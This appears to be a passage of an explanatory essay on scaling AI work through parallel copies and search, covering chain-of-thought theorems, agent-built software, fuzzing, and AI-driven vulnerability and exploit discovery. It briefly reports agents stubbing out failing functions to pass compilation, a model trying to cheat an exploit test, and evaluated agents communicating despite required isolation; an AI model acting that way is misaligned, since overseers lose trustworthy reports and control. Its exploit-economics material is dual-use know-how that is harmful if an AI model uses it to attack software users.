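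They compare one long chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, with a majority vote over many short ones. Their first theorem covers networks with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, and assumes a widely believed but unproven conjecture in complexity theory. One chain whose length grows as a fixed power of the number of points can solve every such problem. If each chain has a fixed maximum length, a vote does barely better than guessing on large problems, even if the number of chains also grows as a power of the number of points.

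A second theorem gives exact numbers for a simplified model in which each step of reasoning looks up the neighbours of one point. If each network is a single path with L links, L − 1 lookups are always enough, but with (L − 2)/2 or fewer the chance of success is exactly 50%. For a path of 100 links, these thresholds are 99 and 49 lookups. A majority vote among a million copies, each making 49 lookups, would still be right only half the time.

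The third theorem covers chains that are long enough to reach the destination if they make lucky choices. The path now has d stages, each offering a short route and one twice as long. If each short route has l links, a searcher who may look up slightly more than 2ld points almost always succeeds when d is large. A searcher limited to slightly less than 1.5ld points beats guessing by a margin that shrinks exponentially with d, so voting would need a number of attempts that grows exponentially with d to make up for it. Here, making each chain about a third longer helps more than adding any feasible number of chains.

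Mirtaheri and colleagues tested this on small networks that they trained from scratch, using graphs that also had dead ends. One network had learned to write only the shortest route. It could not compute far enough ahead to choose correctly at each junction, so it succeeded no more often than random choices would, at a rate of 1/(3 × 4^(d−1)).

| Stages | Chance that one short chain succeeds | Short chains for a 95% chance |
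|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 48 | about 140 |
| 5 | 1 in 768 | about 2,300 |
| 10 | 1 in 786,432 | about 2.4 million |

The experiments went up to five stages, and the last row applies the formula beyond that. Another network, which had learned to write out its whole search, including wrong turns, solved the five-stage problems perfectly with a single longer chain. Three open models with 32 billion parameters each showed a similar pattern on a related problem. They needed roughly a thousand tokens of reasoning to do better than guessing, and voting among several chains helped only after that point. Once the chains were long enough, extra length helped less and less, and adding chains became the better use of computation.

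The theorems apply to copies that work independently. If one copy writes down how far it got and a second continues from there, together they can reach the depth of a long chain without a weight update. This relay takes about as long as one copy working alone, so frozen copies can do deep work, but adding more of them doesn't make it faster.

In some real work, each step depends on the result of the one before. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write tasks for another model, and part of their score depends on whether the tasks have the right difficulty. An agent can check the difficulty only by running the other model on a draft, and it then adjusts the draft based on the result. When the time limit rose from 45 minutes to 180, Kimi K3's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. Four copies with 45 minutes each could write more drafts, but each copy would have time for only a few adjustments.

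### Two large programs written by parallel agents

Two software projects from 2026 show how far parallel copies can get on long tasks that have good tests. In both, an engineer at Anthropic supervised many copies of the company's model Claude. The first produced a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The second translated Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust.

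| | C compiler | Bun |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Early version of Claude Fable 5 |
| Copies at once | 16 | About 64 at the peak |
| Time | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Cost at list prices | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 |
| Size | 100,000 lines | About a million lines added |
| Main checks | Compiler test suites, an existing compiler, real programs | Over a million test assertions, the Rust compiler, reviewing agents |
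| Known faults | Slow output, missing parts | 19 new bugs, since fixed |

Carlini describes a simple set-up in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Each agent claimed a job by writing a file in a shared folder, worked on its own copy of the code, merged its changes into the shared version and then started again with an empty context window. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one.

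This stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, which is one enormous task with one result. All 16 found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so they were no more useful than a single agent. Carlini solved this by compiling most of Linux's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the new one. If the resulting system failed, the fault had to involve one of the selected files. Each test now checked the new compiler on only some of the files, so the agents could work in parallel again, looking for different bugs in different files.

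The finished compiler can build Linux for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It still relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. Near the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked before. Carlini tried hard to remove the remaining limitations and mostly failed. He had given earlier models the same project, and the compiler from Opus 4.5, the previous model, could not compile any large real program, so more copies evidently did not make up for a weaker model.

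The Bun project began with three hours of discussion between the lead engineer and Claude, which produced a guide to translating Zig into Rust. A trial on three files followed. About 50 automated workflows then did the translation, according to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). For each change, one copy wrote the code, and at least two others looked for mistakes, seeing only the change and not the reasoning behind it. Another copy applied the corrections.

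The translation was very quick because each of the 1,448 files was a separate job. According to the project's log, nearly 800,000 lines were added on the first day of commits, but none of that code worked yet. The other ten days were spent mostly on problems that appeared one after another. Sorting out how the parts depended on each other revealed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the workflows divided among 64 copies. Once the code compiled, the program crashed on startup. The copies could run the tests only after fixing that crash, and each round of fixes produced a new list of failures. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

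Sumner reports 19 bugs that the old version did not have. He estimates that the work would have taken three engineers a year, though nobody has tested this. He supervised the project, watching the workflows for most of the 11 days and changing their instructions when they went wrong.

Both accounts come from Anthropic employees describing their own company's model, but there is some outside evidence. Willison (2026) notes in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created widely used compiler tools, reviewed the compiler's code and was generally impressed. Willison (2026) also looked inside his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found signs that it was running the new version of Bun.

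### What the tests contributed

In both projects, the tests guided the work as well as checking the final result. Each copy chose what to work on next from a list of failing tests, which let many copies work without duplicating each other. Running the old tests after every change stopped new work from undoing earlier work. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the copies' environment, and says the verifier has to be nearly perfect or the copies will solve the wrong problem.

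People had written most of these tests before the projects began. Bun's test suite was in TypeScript, so it worked equally well on the Zig and Rust versions. The copies could also compare each new file with the old one, just as Carlini's agents could compare their compiler with GCC. Both projects recreated existing software. A project to design something new would start without a reference version or a complete set of tests, so somebody would have to write the tests and check that they measured the right thing.

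Even a million assertions missed some errors. Rust removes one type of check, along with any code inside it, from released versions of a program. One new bug arose because a necessary instruction was inside such a check, so the feature that needed it worked in development but broke for some users. Also, when Sumner told the copies to make the code compile, they replaced some failing functions with empty ones, which compiled but did nothing. He then told the reviewers to reject suspicious workarounds, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

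### More time or more attempts?

In 2024 METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared agents with human experts on RE-Bench, a set of seven research tasks in machine learning. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, partly because they made several short attempts and kept the best. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents used extra time mainly to try again rather than to build on what they had learned, as people did.

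Those agents are long out of date. The most recent evidence on the effect of working time comes from *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), which gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft and speeding up databases, with limits of 4 to 18 hours. It scored each result from 0% for the starting solution to 100% for an estimate of the best achievable. Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 54.6%, using an average of 211 million tokens per task. Six of the models also ran with shorter limits, down to 1/128 of the full time, and all six did better with more time.

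The results allow a rough comparison between longer attempts and more attempts. Keeping the best of eight full-length attempts, as judged by the hidden final tests, raised the scores of the seven strongest models by about 14 to 18 percentage points. When agents had to choose using the tests available to them, the gain was about half as large, at 7 to 9 points. On five of the tasks, doubling the time limit raised the scores of two of these models by 10 points. Doubling the time therefore helped about as much as making eight attempts and letting the agents choose, though the two figures cover different sets of tasks. But on two of those five tasks, one more hour in a new run added only half a point.

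Agents also had trouble judging their own work. Their solutions scored 18 points lower on average on hidden cases than on the cases they could test, and they overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points. Cole and colleagues chose tasks that leading agents found difficult, so the low scores are weak evidence about ordinary engineering. The scores are also scaled to estimated limits, not human results, so the study can't show whether people still gain more from extra time.

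Other recent studies also compare agents with people. In a pilot of *Buildrix* (2026), agents averaged 78 points on eight building-engineering tasks and engineers averaged 84. *EpiBench* (2026) reports that experts with doctorates took 39 hours to complete its research tasks, while the models took 7 to 26 hours but succeeded far less often. These figures do not show how either group's results would change with a longer or shorter time limit, so they do not confirm or contradict the pattern from RE-Bench.

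Agents sometimes use their time poorly. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents typically stopped making progress on AI research tasks after about nine hours, then kept retrying and repeating similar experiments. The paper links this to the growing amount of text in the context window. An agent in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and never changed course again, although it had 110 hours left. Carlini's method of starting a fresh session for each job, with progress notes in shared files, avoids some of these problems. But a series of short sessions is not equivalent to one long session. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that an agent's results after the same number of hours differed considerably depending on its total time limit, probably because it explores more when it expects to have longer.

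### What copies gain by sharing findings

How much copies gain by sharing depends on what they share. Ten copies guessing at random on a three-digit lock need an average of 1,000 guesses in total, because they repeat guesses that have already failed. If they keep a common list of failed settings, they need about 500. If each dial clicks at the right digit, copies that tell each other which digits they have found need at most 30, because no copy has to find a digit that another has already confirmed. Sharing partial results in this way works only if there is a test for them, such as the click.

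In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol worked through a series of related tasks, either keeping what it had learned or starting afresh each time. When the time allowed per task rose from 15 minutes to an hour, earlier findings gave it a bigger head start but made less difference to the final result, because an agent starting from nothing had time to catch up. The experiment had three repetitions and used one agent on successive tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about parallel copies. It suggests that sharing findings may do more to save the copies time than to improve the best result they can eventually reach.

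Copies can share findings on a large scale without anyone planning it. In August 2026 METR reported that about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Even at an average of 100 tokens each, these would total 7 million tokens, several times what fits in a typical context window. Agents in such a group have to rely on summaries or read only a small part, so they may miss what they need. A mistake can also spread to every copy that reads it, which removes the independence that makes voting useful.

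The copies on the Bun project got in each other's way within two minutes of starting the full translation. One ran a command that set aside unfinished changes in the shared folder, another brought them back, and a third erased uncommitted work. Sumner banned those commands and split the copies between four folders. Giving each copy its own folder would have filled the disk, and the copies would still have had to combine their changes.

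Work that has to happen in order sets a further limit, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If a share q of the work can't be divided, N copies can finish at most

1 / (q + (1 − q)/N)

times as fast as one. If 5% of a project has to happen in order, 16 copies are at most 9 times as fast as one, 64 copies are 15 times as fast, and no number of copies can be more than 20 times as fast.

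## Why does searching for software vulnerabilities suit brute force?

Carlini's compiler project depended on test suites that people had written specially for compilers. Searching for one common kind of security flaw takes much less preparation, because a single general-purpose tool can test almost any C or C++ program quickly and automatically.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something it shouldn't. An exploit is code or data that takes advantage of the flaw. Many vulnerabilities are memory errors. Most operating systems and web browsers are written largely in C and C++, where the programmer must keep track of which parts of memory a program may use. If a program reserves space for 10 characters and then stores 12, the last two overwrite whatever is next to that space. An attacker who controls those two characters may be able to change what the program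 does.

### An alarm for memory errors

A memory error often has no visible effect, because the program carries on with slightly damaged data. Programmers can make such errors visible by building in a sanitizer, a tool that halts the program and reports the error when the program misuses memory or does something else forbidden. *AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012) describes a widely used one from Google.

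AddressSanitizer keeps a map of the program's memory. Each byte of the map covers eight bytes of memory and records how many of them the program may currently use. When the program reserves 10 bytes, the tool marks all of the first eight as permitted, but only two of the next eight. It also places forbidden memory on each side of the reserved space. When the program frees the space, the tool marks it as forbidden and delays its reuse.

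A few added instructions check the map before each read or write. If the program tries to write an 11th byte, which the map marks as off limits, it stops immediately and reports where the error occurred. In the 2012 tests, these checks slowed programs by 73% on average, so an input that normally takes 0.1 seconds to process would take about 0.17 seconds.

Serebryany and colleagues fixed several kinds of false alarm during development and say that the tool has no false positives. It misses some real errors. For example, a write that lands 400 bytes past the end of a 100-byte block may jump over the forbidden strip into another block that the program is allowed to use. The tool also detects an error only when an input triggers it. Missed errors make a search longer but don't add false passes to its results.

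### Fuzzing and its cost

Programmers were using this kind of test for brute-force search long before language models could write code. In fuzzing, they run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watch for crashes. Many fuzzers use a simple form of evolutionary search. They randomly change an existing input, and if the new version reaches code that no earlier input had reached, they add it to an archive for further changes. Böhme and Falk (2020) report in *Fuzzing* that Google had been fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016. It had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects.

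Böhme and Falk measured how the number of bugs found grows with the number of machines, running two popular fuzzers on almost 300 programs for a total of more than four years of processor time. Finding the same bugs twice as fast took twice as many machines. But the number of machines needed grew exponentially with the number of new bugs to be found in the same time. For example, each doubling of machines might add only one bug to the set that a single machine finds in a day.

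| Machines | Time to find the first machine's bugs | Additional bugs found in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 hours | 0 |
| 2 | 12 hours | 1 |
| 16 | 90 minutes | 4 |
| 1,024 | 84 seconds | 10 |
| 1,048,576 | Under a tenth of a second | 20 |

Their explanation uses the same mathematics as coverage on a benchmark. If a random input triggers bug i with probability pᵢ, the expected number of different bugs found after n inputs is

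S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

where the sum covers all the bugs in the program. Each bug is like one task in a benchmark. The fuzzer finds the common ones almost immediately and then needs ever more inputs for the rare ones.

Böhme and Falk simulated thousands of machines by running the fuzzers for hours or months and dividing the recorded times, so that eight hours on one machine counted as one hour on eight. The faster rediscovery of known bugs therefore follows from their method, but the slow growth in new bugs is an empirical finding. Real machines also lose some time coordinating, so a real search would take more machine time than these results suggest. The evidence on actual vulnerabilities is thin because it comes from 25 programs with known flaws, but crashes and the amount of code reached followed the same pattern on most of the other programs. Returns were even worse for some programs.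 On the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines reached no more code than eight by one measure.

Under this law, whoever searches first has the advantage. In an example from the paper, Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding bugs, so it moves to 2.5 million machines and finds five critical bugs. Once Google has fixed these, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need about 250 million machines to find another five.

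### What changes when a model reads the code

FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video, is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reports that an Anthropic model found a flaw in FFmpeg that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years. FFmpeg numbers the sections of each video frame and uses one very high number to mean "no section". If a frame has enough sections, a real one gets that number, and the program writes outside its permitted memory.

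Ordinary video frames have only a few sections, so randomly changing ordinary videos will almost never produce a frame with more than 65,000. But someone who reads the code can notice the clash and build such a frame deliberately.

Reading the code raises pᵢ for some bugs. If one random input in a trillion triggers a bug, a fuzzer trying 10,000 inputs a second will need about three years on average to find it. If a model that reads the code has a 1% chance of finding the same bug in a $20 run, finding it will cost $2,000 on average. But a model's run costs far more than a single fuzzer input, so fuzzing remains the cheaper way to find bugs that random inputs trigger easily.

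The formula should also apply to the model's own runs, since each flaw has some probability of being found in a single run. Progress should slow once repeated runs have found the flaws that are easiest to find. But nobody has published a curve like Böhme and Falk's for a language model, so how quickly it would slow is unknown. The copies may also share blind spots, in which case there will be some flaws that each copy has almost no chance of finding.

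Anthropic's researchers avoid finding the same flaws repeatedly by having copies of the model search different files. One copy first rates every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug, and the others start with the highest-rated files. Each of these copies reads the code, runs the program to check suspected bugs, and either reports a bug with a way to reproduce it or reports that it found nothing. Another copy then reviews the reports and removes trivial ones.

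Switching to a better model can help more than adding copies. Carlini and colleagues gave several models one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points (places where a program accepts input) in well-tested open-source software. They graded the worst crash at each on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control of what the program does next. Claude Opus 4.6 produced about 250 to 275 crashes at levels 1 and 2, one at level 3 and none higher. Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations two months after Opus 4.6, produced 595 at levels 1 and 2 and ten at level 5. With no level 5 successes in about 7,000 attempts, Opus 4.6's average success rate at that level was probably below about one in 2,300. More attempts might have produced a few successes, but they could easily have cost far more than using the better model.

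### A competition with planted flaws

The best-controlled results come from the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), a later analysis of the competition, describes how teams built systems that used language models to find and repair flaws in real C and Java programs without human help. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the winning system, reports that the systems had no internet access during the rounds except to approved language models and the resources they needed to run.

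The organisers had planted flaws in the programs, so they could count what the systems missed as well as what they found. Nobody can count the misses in ordinary software, because the total number of flaws is unknown. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives these figures for the final in August 2025.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 54 of 70 (77%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 43 of 70 (61%) |
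| Other, real flaws found | 18 |
| Code analysed | 54 million lines |
| Calls to language models | 1.9 million |
| Total cost | $359,000 |
| Share of the cost spent on language models | $82,000 |
| Average time to repair a flaw | 45 minutes |

DARPA has also published higher rates of 86% found and 68% repaired. These match the same 54 and 43 flaws divided by 63. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* gives 63 as the number of challenges. DARPA reports rates of 37% and 25% for the semifinal a year earlier.

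A successful task, such as proving that a flaw existed or repairing one, cost about $152 on average. Less than a quarter of the total was spent on language models and the rest on other computing, so the competition tested whole automated systems more than the models. All the finalists together found the 54 flaws, and any single system may have found fewer.

### Searches of real software

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to a program's maintainers) in open-source software. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that the model had ordinary tools for analysing programs, including fuzzers, but no special instructions. Axios also reported that people had validated every find, though at least some of those people worked for Anthropic. A reader commenting on Schneier's *LLMs are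 Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days* (2026) objected that Anthropic had given details of only three of the vulnerabilities.

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of the Firefox browser that has better outside confirmation. Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 files over two weeks. It reported its first memory error after 20 minutes, and by the time the researchers had checked and submitted that one, it had produced 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Anthropic sent 112 reports to Mozilla, Firefox's maker. These included 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Mozilla fixed only about five times that many high-severity vulnerabilities in all of 2025.

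Carlini and colleagues report that about 1,000 Mythos Preview runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total. The runs found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash computers remotely, along with several dozen other findings, at well under $1,000 each. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but no one could have known beforehand which run that would be. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

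Anthropic says that Mythos Preview has found thousands more serious vulnerabilities. Outsiders cannot yet check them, because publishing unfixed vulnerabilities would help attackers, and by April maintainers (the people who look after the code) had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities. For some of the others, Anthropic has published a hash, a short code calculated from a document. The hash will later prove that Anthropic had the document in April, but not that the document describes a real flaw. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of them. However, Anthropic sends its reviewers only the findings it considers most severe, so the ratings of the others may be less reliable.

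According to the security company Intel 471, the firm Aisle also claims that its AI system discovered all 12 zero-days fixed in a January 2026 update to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher quoted by Willison (2026), thinks finding vulnerabilities may be the software engineering problem best suited to language models, partly because it is a search problem in which each attempt gets clear feedback.

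### From a flaw to a working exploit

Writing an exploit is harder than finding a flaw, but it also has a good automatic test. The searcher picks something the program should never be able to do, runs the exploit, and checks whether it happened.

In January 2026, the security researcher Sean Heelan asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write exploits for a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. One of his Opus 4.5 agents had found the zero-day. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes the six scenarios he set up, which had different goals and combinations of security protections. Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, and a run that used the full limit cost about $30 with Opus 4.5.

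The agents produced more than 40 working exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. Most took less than an hour. The hardest needed more than the usual limit. The successful run used 50 million tokens, took just over three hours and cost about $50. Heelan ran four agents at once, so he puts the true cost at about $150.

In some scenarios, success meant making QuickJS start another program, which it cannot normally do. Heelan's test software waited for a network connection that only this other program could make, so a connection proved that the exploit had worked, even if Heelan didn't understand how. heise online's *AI and Security* notes that his checks caught one of the models trying to cheat, so even a test this simple needs protection from the agents it is testing.

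Ten runs give a 95% chance of success only if a single run succeeds at least 26% of the time, so the models were evidently not relying on very rare lucky attempts in these scenarios. Each run was itself a long search in which the agent read code, tried something, looked at the result and tried again. The weights never changed, so whatever an agent worked out about the flaw was in its context window or its files.

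Heelan gives two caveats. First, QuickJS is much less complex than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox and has less than a tenth as much code, so success there doesn't prove that the same models could write exploits for a major browser. Second, the agents didn't invent new general ways to defeat the protections. They used known gaps, as human experts usually do, but combined them in new ways. This makes the agents' achievement less impressive, but it doesn't necessarily make them less dangerous. Steven Byrnes's argument about frozen models concerns tasks that need new concepts, and many exploits apparently need only new combinations of existing concepts.

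The first caveat was serious at the time. When Ben Asher and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the Firefox flaws it had found, it produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts costing about $4,000. An exploit counted as working if it could read and write a file on the target computer. Both worked only in a test version of Firefox that lacked some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox, which keeps a compromised part of the browser away from the rest of the computer.

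A month later, Carlini and colleagues repeated the Firefox experiment with Mythos Preview and got 181 working exploits, again without the sandbox. They report that the model also found and exploited flaws in every major browser, and that in one case its exploit got past the sandbox. They had not trained the model specifically for this, and attribute the improvement to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* independently found a significant improvement over earlier models on simulated multi-step attacks.

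Even several thousand scans of Linux did not lead to a working remote exploit. Mythos Preview found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but Linux's several layers of protection prevented it from exploiting them remotely. It did write exploits for someone who already had an ordinary account on the computer. Carlini and colleagues expect protections that only make an attack tedious to become much weaker, because copies of a model can work through tedious steps quickly, but they expect hard barriers to remain useful.

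All of these searches ran on private copies of the software, where a failed attempt wastes only computing time. Heelan points out that an intruder inside somebody else's network cannot search so freely.

### What a crash does not establish

An AddressSanitizer report proves that a program misused memory on a particular input. A searcher usually has other questions too, and the tests for those are weaker.

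| Question | Test | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Did the program misuse memory? | Sanitizer | Misses some errors |
| Can an attacker exploit the flaw? | Try to write an exploit | Failure doesn't prove that it is impossible |
| How serious is it? | Expert judgement | Slow, and depends on how people use the program |
| Is it new? | Compare it with earlier reports | Others may have found it and kept it secret |
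| Did the program break its own rules on who may do what? | Compare its behaviour with the intended rules | Somebody has to state those rules |

A real bug is not always a new or serious vulnerability. According to Carlini and colleagues, all 112 Firefox reports described real bugs, but 90 of them did not count as vulnerabilities. FFmpeg's 16-year-old flaw is also real, but they think it would be hard to exploit and do not consider it critical. In the DARPA competition, maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the 18 real flaws.

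Reading the code can also make a flaw look less dangerous than it is. Carlini and colleagues at first thought that a standard protection would make a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD impossible to exploit. They did not discover that the protection didn't apply there until the model tried to exploit the flaw. A successful exploit shows that an attacker could use a flaw, which a crash alone does not show, but building an exploit takes more time and money.

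The last row of the table covers logic flaws, where a program runs exactly as written but the code is wrong. Suppose an online shop shows a customer somebody else's invoice. The program has permission to read the memory that holds the invoice, so no sanitizer reports an error. To recognise the problem, the searcher has to know that customers should see only their own invoices.

Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview often understands what a program is supposed to do, and that it found ways to log in without a password and to gain administrator privileges. But they no longer had a nearly perfect way to check its reports. If real logic flaws are rare among the suspected ones, a check that wrongly passes even a few reports per hundred can approve more false reports than real ones.

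A programmer can sometimes turn a logic flaw into something a machine can detect. For the shop, she could create two test customers and write a check that fails if one ever receives the other's invoice. Copies of a model could then search for ways to break that rule, just as they search for crashes. But she has to write new rules for each program, and the search will miss violations of any rule she didn't think of. Memory errors are easier because nearly the same rules apply to every C program.

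### Reports, repairs and the defenders' head start

A search that costs a few dollars per attempt can produce reports much faster than people can read them. If a maintainer spends an hour on each report and 5% are correct, finding each real flaw takes 20 hours of reading. Many open-source projects have few maintainers, and Ben Asher and colleagues acknowledge that these maintainers are already overloaded. Flooding them with unchecked reports may delay fixes for real flaws.

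A searcher can spare maintainers most of this work by running an automatic test before sending anything. Mozilla's engineers said three things helped them trust Anthropic's reports: a minimal input that triggered the problem, a detailed demonstration, and a proposed repair. After checking several reports, Mozilla asked for all the rest in bulk, including crashes that might not matter for security. But even correct reports take time. Anthropic pays professional reviewers to check the most serious findings before it sends them, which protects maintainers but slows the process.

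Defenders can run the same search as attackers, and they benefit from going first. Suppose a defender makes n runs and repairs everything they find. A flaw with probability p per run escapes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and an attacker who then makes n runs with the same model finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Multiplying the two and adding up over all flaws gives

flaws left for the attacker to find = S(2n) − S(n)

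An attacker with the same budget as the defender can expect to find as many flaws she missed as she would have found by doubling her own search. If each doubling finds two more flaws, this attacker can expect to find two, and one with a hundred times her budget can expect to find about 13.

The calculation assumes that the attacker's model is no better than the defender's. A better model can raise the probability of finding flaws that earlier searches had almost no chance of reaching, as happened with FFmpeg after years of fuzzing. That is why Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at building complete attacks as one of the main reasons for the limited release.

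The calculation also assumes that defenders repair what they find, which is the slower step. Writing a repair can be quick, as the 45-minute average in the DARPA competition shows, but checking it is harder than checking a crash. Ben Asher and colleagues say that a repair has to remove the flaw and leave the program's normal functions intact. A maintainer can test the first requirement by running the crashing input again, but the second depends on the program's test suite, which can miss errors in repairs as in any other code. The researchers therefore recommend that people review a model's repairs as carefully as anyone else's. In the DARPA competition, the systems repaired 43 planted flaws but offered only 11 repairs for real ones, all in Java programs.

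A patch protects only those who install it. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) call the time between a patch's release and its installation the patch gap, and note that a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Attackers no longer have to search the whole program, and can test exploits on an old copy of the software. When Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws, it chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One exploit took half a day and cost less than $1,000. Such work used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks, which gave organisations some time to install updates. Those that still wait weeks have lost much of that protection.

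## Which dangerous tasks offer no quick, repeatable test?

A sanitizer returns a clear result in a fraction of a second, on a private copy of the program, as often as the searcher likes. Most tasks that people worry about lack at least one of these advantages, and how much search can achieve depends on which one is missing.

### What makes a test useful

Checking a solution can be much easier than finding one, as with a sudoku. It can also be much harder. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in seconds but which would take years to evaluate. He lists five properties of tasks that are easy to verify:

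- **Objective:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Fast:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scalable:** many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- **Low in noise:** the result closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- **Graded:** the result ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

A test's speed limits how many rounds a search can run, and its scalability limits how many copies of a model the search can use at once. Noise lets some wrong answers pass. Graded scores let an evolutionary search build on partial progress. The tests for the median function did well on all five criteria because the programmer had written the test cases in advance. Wei notes that such preparation can turn a slow check into a quick one, as an answer key does for a mathematics contest.

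Heelan notes that an exploit writer can do the whole search offline, on her own copy of the program, and take only the finished exploit to the real target. He suggests that automation may be harder when an agent has to search in the real environment and some actions end the search for good. Willison (2025) quotes a similar requirement from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, that the environment be resettable so the system can start a new attempt.

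A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, ends the search with probability q, and otherwise changes nothing. If the searcher keeps trying until one or the other happens, then

chance of eventual success = p / (p + q)

For attempts that succeed 1% of the time, this gives:

| Chance that an attempt ends the search | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
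| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |

The number of copies doesn't appear in the formula, so a thousand copies working on the same target reach the end sooner but are no more likely to succeed than one. To improve the odds, the searcher has to make each attempt more likely to succeed or less likely to end the search, for instance by doing more of the work offline.

### Delay, noise and opponents who react

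If each round of a search has to wait for the results of the previous one, the time a test takes limits how many rounds fit into a year.

| Time to get a result | Rounds in a year |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 315 million |
| 1 minute | 526,000 |
| 1 day | 365 |
| 1 week | 52 |
| 1 month | 12 |
| 6 months | 2 |

More copies can supply more candidates for each round, but they can't add rounds. Suppose each round's candidates vary around the previous winner in a bell curve with the same spread. The best of 100 candidates would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so twelve monthly rounds of 100 would gain about 30 standard deviations. Testing all 1,200 in one round would gain only about 3.3. The difference would be smaller in real searches, which gain less per round as improvements become harder to find.

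A mistake also does more harm when there are few rounds. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), AI agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA that bind to a chosen protein, and a laboratory tested about 1,000 candidates in each of three rounds. For myoglobin, a protein found in muscle, the success rate among new designs fell from 10.2% in the first round to 3.7% in the second, then rose to 33.5% in the third. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall that large, so the second round's designs were probably worse. With only two rounds, the agents would have ended with a lower success rate than they started with.

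Noise is expensive in a different way. Suppose 10% of people respond to one message and 11% to another. By the usual standards, a comparison should have no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and at least an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average response rate and d is the difference between the two rates. For 10% and 11%, this gives about 15,000 people per group. Telling 10% from 10.1% would take about 1.4 million.

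However, a searcher doesn't need that much certainty about every pair of messages. If 900 people see each message, the random error in its response rate has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Suppose the true rates of 100 messages also have a standard deviation of 1 point. The search would then need 90,000 people, and the true rate of the best-looking message would be about 1.8 points above average, half its apparent lead.

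Some tasks allow only one attempt, so the chance of success is p, the success rate of a single attempt, however many copies are available. The copies can write a thousand plans beforehand, but they have to choose between them by judgement, which helps little if their judgement is poor.

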